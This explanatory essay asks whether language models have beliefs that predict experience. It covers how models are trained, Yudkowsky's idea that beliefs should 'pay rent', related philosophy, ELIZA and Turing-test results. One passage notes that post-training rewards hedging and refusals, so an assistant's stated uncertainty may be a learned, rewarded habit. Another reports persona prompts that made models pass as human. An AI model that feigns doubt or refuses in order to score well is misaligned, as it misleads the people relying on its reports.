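# Do Language Models Have Beliefs That Predict Experience? Prediction, Grounding and Understanding in Machines and People

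## How language models are trained and used

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on text to assign probabilities to what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models and answer questions on almost any subject in fluent sentences. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models have beliefs, and about whether such beliefs would be about the world or only about the text that people write about it.

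Suppose a woman holds a rubber ball at shoulder height and asks a friend and a language model what will happen if she lets go. Both answer that the ball will fall. The friend fairly clearly expects to see the ball drop and hear it bounce. He may put out a foot to keep it from rolling under the sofa, and he would be astonished if it hung in the air. Whether the model has any comparable expectations depends a good deal on how it came to produce the same words.

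### Tokens, probabilities and log loss

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries for Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download. The software turns each token of the input into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list for a token using the lists for the tokens before it. In the phrase "The cat sat on the", an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), the list for "sat" at first holds information about that word alone, but after some layers it may also include the information that "cat" was the subject. From the last token's final list, the network computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary, such as "mat"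 or "banana", comes next. These probabilities add up to 1.

To produce text, the software draws one token from this distribution, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the input and runs the network again. It produced the sentence about the ball through a series of these draws. On another run the same model may word its answer differently, or occasionally give a different answer, so a single reply is weaker evidence about the model than the probabilities it was drawn from.

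Training needs a way to score those probabilities. The text itself supplies the right answers, and it supplies one at every position. Given "Mike Trout plays for the", as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain, a model predicts what follows "Mike", what follows "Mike Trout", and so on to the end. The score at each position is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

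loss = −log₂ *p*

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She let go of the ball and it fell". If the model gave "fell" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 1 bit. If it gave "fell" a probability of only 0.01, the loss is about 6.6 bits. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. The loss for a whole passage is the sum of the losses at each token, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

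On average, a model gets the lowest log loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies, which matters for any talk of degrees of belief. Suppose "fell" follows in 70% of similar passages and "rolled" in the other 30%. A model that gives "fell" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.10 bits for a model that gives it 0.9 and 1 bit for one that gives it 0.5. The 0.88 bits come from uncertainty in the text itself, and no amount of training on such passages removes them.

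OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the average loss of several models on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki does not expect any model to reach a loss of zero, and the lowest possible loss on this data is unknown.

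A low loss shows that a model predicts a body of text well, not that the text is true. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind made a similar objection to OpenAI's measure. If most passages on a subject repeat the same mistake, a model gets a lower log loss by predicting the mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world. Whether it does so indirectly, because the world shaped the text, has long been disputed.

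### What training changes and what stays fixed

The adjustable numbers in the network are its weights. They start out random, and the first predictions are useless. The software then works through the training text in batches. For each batch it computes the average loss *L* and, for every weight *w*, the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It moves each weight a small step against its slope,

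*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η sets the size of the step, and goes on to the next batch. This procedure is gradient descent. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it with the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*: after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", training raises the probability of "way".

Training adjusts a model's weights to make "fell" likely after "let go of the ball and it" because this lowers the loss, probably on many passages about dropping, throwing and spilling things. Developers don't enter the fact that balls fall, so they cannot simply look up what a model believes about balls.

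The weights last from one use to the next, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, do not. Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations of the world in the activations and treat the weights as the store of what the model has learned. This is loosely like the difference between what the friend knows about balls in general and what he is thinking as he watches this one.

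A model's context window limits how much input it can take in at once. Google DeepMind gives 128,000 tokens for the smaller Gemma 4 models and 256,000 for the larger ones. For Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages. A model can use only the information in its weights and this window. If the woman adds that her ball is really a balloon full of helium, "rise" should become more likely than "fall" for the rest of the conversation. A new conversation starts without that information, because the weights didn't change. A product can save notes and put them back into the window later, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

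Developers normally don't keep training a model while people use it, although they could. Answering a question only requires running the network. Learning from the question would also require calculating a slope for every weight, and it would need a correct answer to score against, which users rarely supply. The same weights also serve many people, and developers who have tested them are reluctant to let strangers' conversations change them.

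The information in a model's weights therefore goes out of date. Gemma 4's training data end in January 2025, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the model's documentation 2 April 2026. By then the weights lacked information about more than a year of events, and the documentation warns of outdated facts. A person who reads a news article revises his beliefs for good, whereas a model given the same article in its context window has the information only while the article stays there.

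### Base models, assistants and agents

Pretraining, or training on text alone, produces a base model. A base model continues documents, so it does not always answer a question. Given "What happens if I drop a ball?", it may well produce another question, since on a school worksheet one question follows another.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of instructions and good replies. They also have people or other AI systems rate its responses, and adjust the weights so that highly rated responses become more likely. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer instead of a rater. Many current models, including Gemma 4 in its "thinking mode", also write out a chain of reasoning before they reply.

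Post-training changes what the probabilities mean. When a base model gives "fall" a probability of 0.9, that is an estimate of how text of this kind continues. An assistant's 0.9 also reflects which replies earned good ratings, so it is no longer a forecast about any body of text. Post-training also affects expressions of doubt. The Gemma Team included post-training examples that encourage hedging and refusals, and found that this improved scores for factual accuracy. So when an assistant writes "I'm not sure", the sentence alone does not show whether the assistant is in some uncertain internal state or has learned to hedge on questions of that sort because hedged replies do well.

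Much of what post-training adds to a model does not show up in its pretraining loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz notes that the comparison between models is a little unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. But the gap between a poor assistant and a good one is clearly too large for the base model's loss to explain.

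An agent is a model that acts through tools and reads the results. In an example from the Gemma Team's report, a user wants a train ticket to Rome. The model outputs a line of tokens in a special format that names a search function and gives Athens as the departure point and Rome as the destination. The network generates this line as it does any other text, but the software around it recognises the format, runs the search and puts the timetable into the context window. The model then continues from there. Other tools let a model run programs, search the web or operate a computer.

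Arguments about "language models" often hold for one of these systems and fail for another. The objection that a model has only ever learned to predict text is true of a base model but only partly true of an assistant. The objection that a model never finds out whether it was right has some force against an assistant without tools, but much less against an agent that runs its own program and reads the error message. If the agent's weights are fixed, though, it keeps what it learned only until the task ends. People can also make the opposite mistake and credit a base model with an agent's abilities. An agent that gets the right answer by running a physics simulation has shown that it can use a simulator, but this is little evidence of what its base model had learned about how objects fall.

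### Images, sound and the results of actions

Most leading language models now take in more than text. The early GPT models received only text, and many discussions of these questions assume that this is still true of models in general. Gemma 4 takes in images as patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Each patch becomes a list of numbers of the same form as a word's embedding, and a single image can take up as many as 1,120 places in the input. The 12-billion-parameter version also accepts raw sound, in 40-millisecond slices of 640 numbers each. Video goes in as a series of still frames. The same network could therefore receive the sentence about the ball, a photograph of it in mid-air and the sound of the bounce.

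Gemma 4 can take a picture as input, but its output is still text, so it assigns probabilities to words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, images, audio and video and produces video. A user could ask it to show the ball falling instead of describing the fall.

Tool results differ from the other kinds of input because they depend on what the model did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports a new high score on a test in which models run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. The model has to choose an experiment, and no person wrote the result it gets back. This is closer to the friend's position than reading about balls is, but the system is still simulated, and everything reaches the model as tokens.

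### Three separate questions

When people ask whether the model "really knows" that the ball will fall, they may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether the model has any internal state that deserves to be called a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein split this into whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them. They find strong evidence for the representations and leave the question of dispositions open. Levinstein and Herrmann regard the matter as largely empirical, and warn against settling it by asking the model. A model can produce a reasonable-sounding report of its beliefs without consulting any internal record of them.

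A separate question is whether the state, whatever one calls it, constrains predictions about the world by making some observations more likely and others less likely. Changing the ball example can test this. If the model's probabilities shift correctly when the woman is in an orbiting space station, is under water, or is holding the balloon instead, the model is using more than a stock phrase. If it predicts "fall" in every case, it may only be repeating the phrase.

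People can disagree about understanding even when they agree about every prediction. Levinstein and Herrmann open their paper with a parable by the blogger Scott Alexander that contains two such disagreements. In the first, one child is amazed that an AI has come to understand water by reading, and another replies that it has only learned relations between words and has no idea how it feels to be wet. In the second, two angels have the same argument about some human chemists, and the sceptical angel says the chemists merely relate the physical world to their own thought-forms.

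The answers can also differ in ordinary cases. A printed tide table predicts high water to within minutes, but nobody thinks it has beliefs. The friend believes that the ball will fall and can say roughly where it will land, but he may not know why things fall.

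## What it means for a belief to pay rent in anticipated experience

The idea that beliefs should "pay rent" comes from *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. Yudkowsky advises asking what any belief leads you to expect, and giving it up if the answer is nothing. We apply the same idea when we swap the rubber ball for a helium balloon to see whether a model's prediction changes.

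The essay opens with the old puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it. One person says yes, because the tree makes vibrations in the air. Another says no, because no brain processes them. Yudkowsky imagines the two walking into the forest together. Both expect to find the tree in the same place. If they had left a recorder beside it, they would expect to hear the same thing on playback. They would also expect the same trace from an electroencephalograph attached to any brain in the world. They disagree about the word "sound" but anticipate the same experiences.

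Belief in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, fails in a different way. Yudkowsky complains that believers invoked phlogiston only after seeing a fire, to explain whatever the fire had done, so nobody could use the idea to predict what a fire would do. This is a bit unfair to the history, because the theory did suggest that a metal should get lighter when it burns, though metals in fact get heavier. Some defenders then supposed that phlogiston had negative weight, which is much closer to the after-the-fact explanation Yudkowsky criticizes.

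Yudkowsky also invents a novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen. An English professor teaches that Wilkinsen is a "retropositional author", which you can tell because the books exhibit "alienated resublimation". Asked what resublimation is, the professor can only say that it is characteristic of retropositional thought, and can explain retropositional thought only in terms of resublimation. A student who memorises both phrases will pass the quiz but still have no idea what to expect from the books. Yudkowsky calls beliefs like these "floating", meaning that they connect to each other but not to any anticipated experience.

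The student does expect something, which is a good mark. Yudkowsky returned to this in *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), where the invented label is "post-utopian". The professor's opinion has visible consequences, because students who write the wrong phrase lose marks, but these don't show that the books have any feature the label describes. That distinction matters a good deal for a system that learns by predicting what people write. Yudkowsky also allows that such a label might turn out to be meaningful. If many professors, working separately, sorted new pieces by unknown authors in the same way, they would be detecting something in the writing, and their belief would pay rent even if none of them could define the term.

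### The bowling ball

It would be easy to conclude that a good belief simply is an expectation of some sight or sound. Yudkowsky rejects this. Nobody sees the atoms in a brick, and people infer even the floor under their feet from the light it reflects. Suppose you drop a bowling ball from the roof of a tall building, next to a clock with a ticking second hand, and have to say where the hand will be when you hear the crash. To answer, you need beliefs such as that the building is about 120 metres tall and that gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 m/s². Neither of these is an expectation of any experience, but together they produce one. A ball dropped from a height *h* falls for

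*t* = √(2*h*/*g*) = √(240/9.8) ≈ 4.9 seconds.

Yudkowsky concludes that if the clock's second hand was on the 12 when you dropped the ball, you should expect to see it on the 1 when you hear the crash five seconds later.

This leaves out the time the sound takes to come back up. Sound travels through air at roughly 343 metres per second, so it needs another 0.35 seconds to cover 120 metres, and the crash should reach you after about 5.3 seconds. (Air resistance might add a tenth of a second or so.) If the clock's second hand moves once a second, the correction changes the answer, because the hand is still one mark short of the 1 at 4.9 seconds but has reached it by 5.3. So Yudkowsky's answer is right, but getting there strictly requires a belief about the speed of sound, which is also something nobody sees.

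False beliefs can pay rent as well as true ones. Someone who wrongly thinks the building is only 60 metres tall will expect the crash after about 3.7 seconds, which is a definite prediction even though it is wrong. The metaphor blurs this a little because "paying rent" suggests that the prediction succeeds. It is clearer to say that a belief pays rent if it leads someone to consider some observations more likely, and others less likely, than they would without it. The belief's accuracy depends on whether the observations it predicts then occur.

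### Measuring the rent in bits

Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, but probability theory supplies a fairly obvious one. Call the belief, or hypothesis, *H* and a possible observation *E*. Then *H* pays rent on *E* if

P(*E* | *H*) ≠ P(*E* | not *H*),

where the left side is the probability of *E* supposing that *H* is true and the right side is its probability supposing that *H* is false. The logarithm of their ratio gives the size of the difference in bits:

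log₂ [ P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*) ].

Suppose *H* is the belief that the woman's ball is solid rubber, and *E* is that it bounces back above her knee. Suppose also that *E* has a probability of 0.9 if *H* is true and 0.3 if it is false. A high bounce then counts for *H* by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A low bounce has a probability of 0.1 if *H* is true and 0.7 if it is false, so it counts against *H* by about 2.8 bits. Someone who started at even odds would be 75% confident of rubber after a high bounce and 12.5% confident after a low one.

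These bits are on the same scale as the log loss that developers use to train language models. When the ball bounces high, a forecaster who assumes it is rubber has a loss of 0.15 bits and one who assumes it is something else has a loss of 1.74, so the difference is the same 1.6 bits.

The probabilities of a high and a low bounce must add up to 1, so if *H* makes a high bounce more likely, it makes a low one less likely by the same amount. A result can therefore support a belief only if the opposite result would have counted against it. People who can fit their theory to any result after the event break this rule when they count the result in its favour. For a floating belief, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible observation, and its logarithm is 0.

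The number also depends on what "not *H*" covers. A high bounce is weak evidence that a ball is rubber if it might otherwise be a tennis ball, but nearly settles the matter if it might otherwise be a lump of putty. A belief's rent therefore depends on the alternatives it is compared with.

### Peirce, the verificationists and Popper

Philosophers had been making similar proposals for well over a century. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed that our idea of a thing is only our idea of its practical effects. To call a body heavy, for example, means only that it will fall if nothing holds it up. Peirce thought it foolish for Catholics and Protestants to think they disagree about whether communion wine is really blood if they agree about all its effects on the senses.

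The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) recounts how his friend William James used the same method on a dispute very like the one about the tree. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. James replied that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and doesn't if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people say which meaning they intend, they have nothing left to argue about.

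Peirce's early version was stricter than Yudkowsky's. If the effects are the whole of the idea, then a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anything touches it is neither hard nor soft in any sense that matters. Peirce accepted this in 1878 and said there would be no falsity in calling such a diamond soft. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he later defined hardness by what would happen if someone were to rub the diamond, so a diamond could be hard even if no one ever rubbed it. That is much closer to the view of Yudkowsky, who doesn't object to unobserved facts.

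The logical positivists, a group of mainly Viennese philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s, made a similar idea into a criterion of meaning. Carl Hempel explains in *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950) that, under this criterion, a sentence makes a meaningful assertion only if logic and definitions alone make it true or false, or if experience could at least in principle test it. The English positivist A. J. Ayer concluded that philosophers who had tried to describe a reality beyond all possible experience had produced nonsense, in a passage reproduced in University of Notre Dame lecture notes (2011).

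The positivists never found a wording of their principle that worked. Cosma Shalizi's *Logical Positivism* describes a series of increasingly hedged formulations, each at risk of being vague, rejecting everything interesting or accepting anything at all. Critics have also asked whether the principle meets its own standard, since it is hard to say what anyone would observe if it were false. Yudkowsky's rule avoids most of these problems because it is only a rule of thumb, which can be useful without being a truth about meaning. In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, he says that asking about a belief's sensory consequences can give an excellent hint that the belief may be floating, but denies that the question defines which statements are meaningful.

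The New World Encyclopedia's *Logical positivism* describes Karl Popper as a main critic of verification. He proposed falsification instead, which requires a scientific theory to rule something out. Yudkowsky partly agrees, saying that it is even better to ask what a belief prohibits than what it predicts. But Popper wanted to separate science from everything else, and he denied that passing a test makes a theory any more probable. The version in bits has no such restriction, and it better handles beliefs that strictly forbid nothing. The belief that a coin lands heads 60% of the time is compatible with any run of tosses, but compared with the belief that the coin is fair, it gains 0.26 bits from every head and loses 0.32 bits on every tail. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it is 2.9 bits ahead, a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 to 1.

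### Beliefs that face observation in groups

Suppose you drop the bowling ball and hear the crash after 4.8 seconds instead of the 5.3 you predicted. The building might be only 100 metres tall, gravity might be about 12 m/s², or the clock might be running slow. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that this is normal, because we can test beliefs against observation only as a group, and when a prediction fails, we can't tell by logic alone which belief is wrong.

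This isn't a serious objection to Yudkowsky's test, because his bowling-ball example already assumes that beliefs make predictions together. The formula can allow for this too, since P(*E* | *H*) averages over everything else that might be true alongside *H*, weighted by how probable each possibility is. Suppose the prediction fails, and you only guessed the building's height, whereas thousands of measurements support the figure for gravity. The error is then almost certainly in the height, which you can check by measuring the building.

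Quine's point still has some force. Someone determined enough can protect almost any belief by giving up others, as some chemists did when they gave phlogiston a negative weight. And a failed prediction often leaves it unclear whether the belief being tested was wrong or another assumption was.

### Mathematics and morality

Mathematics fits the test less well. It is hard to say what anyone should expect to see because there are infinitely many prime numbers. The positivists exempted mathematics from the test because they held it to be true by logic and definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce later counted work on diagrams and equations as a kind of experience, in which a mathematician carries out an operation and observes the result. That is plausible for simple arithmetic. Someone who believes that 7 × 8 = 56 and lays seven rows of eight tiles will expect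 to use 56 tiles.

The requirement is harder to apply to the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, however large, there is a way to pick one member from each. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's *No Logical Positivist I* (2008), one reader asked what anybody would experience differently if the axiom were false. Another replied that the only expectation is about proofs, namely that if the axiom contradicts some theory, a long enough list of logically valid statements will eventually include one that shows the contradiction. This is a real but rather limited expectation, and many mathematicians would deny that it captures what they believe.

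The formula also has a problem with mathematical beliefs. If *H* is a theorem, "not *H*" is impossible, so P(*E* | not *H*) has no definite value. But people are uncertain about sums they haven't done, and they learn something by doing them. Standard probability theory can't represent this because it treats everyone as already knowing all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

Moral beliefs seem to predict nothing. Someone who comes to think that eating meat is wrong doesn't expect the meat to look or taste any different. He may expect to feel guilty, but that is a prediction about himself, just as the student's expectation of a good mark was a prediction about the professor. Verificationists often concluded that moral statements express feelings and state no facts, a link that the University of Notre Dame notes describe as natural. Yudkowsky proposes the test for arguments over a "seemingly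 factual question", so people who think morality isn't a matter of fact can exempt moral beliefs from it. Those who think it is will regard moral beliefs as an exception, and the test gives them no reason to change their minds.

### The unobservable past and the vanishing photon

Some statements about the past can't be tested but still seem meaningful. Yudkowsky's example in *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012) is the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. No one will ever observe anything that bears on this claim, yet it is surely false. Peirce argued that nobody can say whether the contents of lost ancient books and other forgotten facts would remain unknown after a million years of investigation. His argument is reasonable for lost books but not very persuasive for the cake.

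Treating a belief about the past as a set of predictions is odd even when there is plenty of evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on Peirce's maxim, "John F. Kennedy was assassinated" becomes a list of things people will find if they read history books or watch the television footage. But the statement is about what happened to Kennedy. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this problem because it requires only that the belief have consequences for what people find, not that it be about those consequences.

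*Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) describes a harder case. Someone sends a photon, a particle of light, into empty space, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries it so far away that it can never affect anyone on Earth. Suppose a rival theory is identical to current physics except that photons vanish at that distance. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is exactly 1 for every observation that anyone on Earth could make, so under a strict reading of the formula, the belief that the photon still exists is floating.

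Yudkowsky answers that nobody needs to hold this as a separate belief. People believe general laws of physics, which predict a great deal of experience, and those laws imply that the photon continues. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible". The photon's vanishing would be an additional invisible, because it needs its own law, and every extra law makes a theory less probable before any evidence comes in. On the measure Yudkowsky uses, each bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. If the vanishing clause takes 10 bits, the rival theory starts out about a thousand times less probable than current physics, and no observation will ever make up the difference. So to show that a statement floats, one has to check both its own ratio and whether it follows from other beliefs that do predict experience. No such beliefs support "retropositional".

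*This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020), a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, takes the stricter view, so verificationism appears to have at least one living defender, contrary to what Shalizi thought. The reply argues that "the photon exists" is meaningless because it adds nothing to equations that already give all the predictions. It does not claim that the photon disappears.

I suspect that most readers will find the colony ship decisive against this.

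Yudkowsky imagines launching a ship whose passengers will be beyond all contact with Earth by the time they settle. The launch may be worth the cost if they will go on to live happily, but not if the ship will blink out of existence on the way. Nobody on Earth will ever observe which happens, but the people deciding whether to launch need a belief about it. *This Territory Does Not Exist* calls this a tough question and expresses trust that altruism will remain much the same, without explaining how.

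### Comfort and usefulness

A belief may also be worth having for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as comforting the believer or giving them the confidence to attempt something difficult. James took such effects seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sometimes wrote as if religious belief making someone feel better were part of what "God exists" means in practice. Peirce disliked where James and others took his idea, and renamed his own version "pragmaticism" to distinguish it from theirs.

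The objection is right that beliefs can benefit people in several ways, and Yudkowsky's advice to discard any belief that stops yielding predictions is too sweeping if he means it as advice about how to live. But comfort comes from holding a belief, whether or not it is true. A man convinced that he can fly may enjoy the belief for years, but, as Yudkowsky observes in *The Useful Idea of Truth*, only its truth could save him once he steps off a cliff. Anyone who recommends a belief because it is comforting is also predicting that people who hold it will feel better, and that prediction can be wrong.

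### A rule for judging beliefs

All of this concerns whether a belief is a good one to have, and leaves open what makes something a belief. Yudkowsky calls the student's opinion of Wilkinsen a belief "if you can call it that", but when he advises people to evict floating beliefs, he assumes that they have some. By ordinary standards, the student does believe that Wilkinsen is retropositional. He says so sincerely, would argue with someone who denied it, and would be annoyed to find out that the professor had made the word up.

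Therefore, if an internal state of a language model predicted nothing about the world, that wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs, because the state might be a floating belief like the student's. Accurate prediction wouldn't be enough to show that the model has beliefs either, since a tide table predicts well and has none.

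## ELIZA, lookup tables and learned models

People who doubt that language models have beliefs often compare them to ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA could hold a conversation of sorts, but it made no predictions, whereas even a tide table makes good ones. The comparison depends on how ELIZA worked.

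### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

ELIZA ran from a script, a list of keywords with rules for each (Weizenbaum, 1966). The largest list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords. When a user typed a sentence, the program read it from left to right and looked up each word. It kept only the first phrase that contained a keyword, treating commas and full stops as the ends of phrases.

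Weizenbaum ranked ELIZA's keywords to determine which one the program would use when a sentence contained several. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". A reply based on "I", such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you", would be rather dull. Weizenbaum gave "everybody" the higher rank, so the program could answer "Who in particular are you thinking of".

The program then compared the phrase with patterns listed under the chosen keyword. In Weizenbaum's example, the user types "It seems that you hate me". The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, splits this into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply template is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where the 3 stands for the third piece, so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you".

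If a pattern didn't fit, ELIZA tried the next one under the same keyword. It also swapped pronouns before trying any pattern, so "You are very helpful" became "I are very helpful". A pattern containing "I are" then matched this and produced the reply "What makes you think I am very helpful". Most patterns had several reply templates, which ELIZA used in rotation to avoid repeating itself.

ELIZA could also return to something the user had said earlier. When "my" was the highest-ranked keyword, the program replied as usual but also made up a second reply and stored it. If the user later typed something without a keyword, the program could print the stored reply, or a filler such as "Please go on" if it had nothing stored. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says early on that her boyfriend made her come, and much later types only "Bullies". ELIZA then printed a question about whether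 that had anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". It did so because it had found no keyword in "Bullies", though the question reads like the remark of a thoughtful listener.

*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes finding an original printout of the program in Weizenbaum's archives and getting it to run again on an emulated 1960s computer.

### Why ELIZA could not be surprised

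In Weizenbaum's example, one of ELIZA's templates turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means. So if the woman with the rubber ball types "I am sure it will fall", ELIZA can output "How long have you been sure it will fall". If she types "rise" instead of "fall", the program processes the sentence the same way and only the copied word changes.

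ELIZA's stored replies and the counters that rotated its templates changed during a conversation. But they depended only on what the user typed, so dropping the ball didn't affect them unless she typed something about it. ELIZA also assigned no probabilities to what she might type next. Because it had no expectations, no observation could count for or against anything in it.

Weizenbaum wrote the script to imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing. This made ELIZA's lack of knowledge hard to notice. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

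Weizenbaum held that the script did contain some information about the world. The rule that answers "Everybody hates me" by asking for a particular person relies on the hypothesis that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. This is a fair point, and the hypothesis could be false. But it was Weizenbaum's hypothesis, and the program had no way of testing it. If a user insisted that she meant everybody, ELIZA would search her answer for keywords and carry on as before.

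He also proposed testing understanding by whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, which is a better test than whether it can keep a conversation going. If a man says that he isn't married and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands may guess that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA couldn't do this because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. Current language models keep the conversation in their context window and make inferences like this easily. Weizenbaum argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines ever understand completely.

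### The ELIZA effect and the Turing test

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. The philosopher Ned Block wrote in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA privately. Researchers now call the tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum thought that users supply the understanding themselves, by assuming that their partner has background knowledge and reasons for what it says and interpreting each reply accordingly.

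The effect makes it risky to judge what a system believes from how it comes across in conversation. An experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) included ELIZA and gives some idea of the size of the problem. In each round, a participant exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes chose which was the person. A machine's win rate is how often participants chose it as the person, so a machine that nobody could tell from a human would score 50%. Some of the language models received a persona prompt with instructions to write like an introverted young person who uses slang. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations.

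| Machine | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person nearly three times out of four. The low scores in the table are more useful for thinking about belief, because GPT-4o could answer questions on almost any subject yet did no better than ELIZA, a program with a few dozen keywords. An earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), had a similar result, with ELIZA judged human 22% of the time and the best version of GPT-3.5 20%. Some of the people who chose ELIZA in the newer study said it was too sarcastic or rude to be an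 AI.

The persona prompt also doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its weights. The model had learned the same things about the world in both conditions, so the difference came mostly from its manner. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't fully explain the results, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual human in every round. That is true, but seeming human is different from being right about things. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

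### What "pattern matching" means

ELIZA literally matched patterns. Language models work quite differently, though critics say they match patterns too. If the input is "She let go of the balloon and it", ELIZA's therapist script has no keyword for it, so the program prints a filler or a reply it stored earlier.

A Markov chain, in its simplest form, is a table of word counts. To predict the next word, it looks up the last few words and checks what followed them in its training text. With a memory of two words, the rule is

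P(next word | last two words) = count(last two words, then next word) / count(last two words).

If "and it" appears 1,000 times in the training text and "fell" comes next 40 times, the chain gives "fell" a probability of 0.04. The chain already goes beyond ELIZA because its predictions can be wrong. If "fell" comes next, the chain's log loss is 4.6 bits. But the chain makes the same prediction for a ball as for a balloon, since both sentences end in "and it". A memory of three words would separate the two, but not if both sentences ended in "in the garden and it". Each extra word of memory also makes the sequences rarer, until most of them never occur in the training text and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

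Block imagined a table that has no such gaps because it lists whole conversations. If the table contains the woman's remark about the balloon, it also contains a sensible reply that somebody wrote in advance.

A trained network computes its prediction from the whole input, so "balloon" can affect the probability of "rose" from many words away. It can also represent "balloon" and "airship" by similar lists of numbers, and so make similar predictions for them even where the training text mentioned only one. Calling this pattern matching doesn't specify what the network computes. It might be using a stock phrase, a rough association between balloons and rising, or a computation that predicts correctly in most situations where balloons rise or fall.

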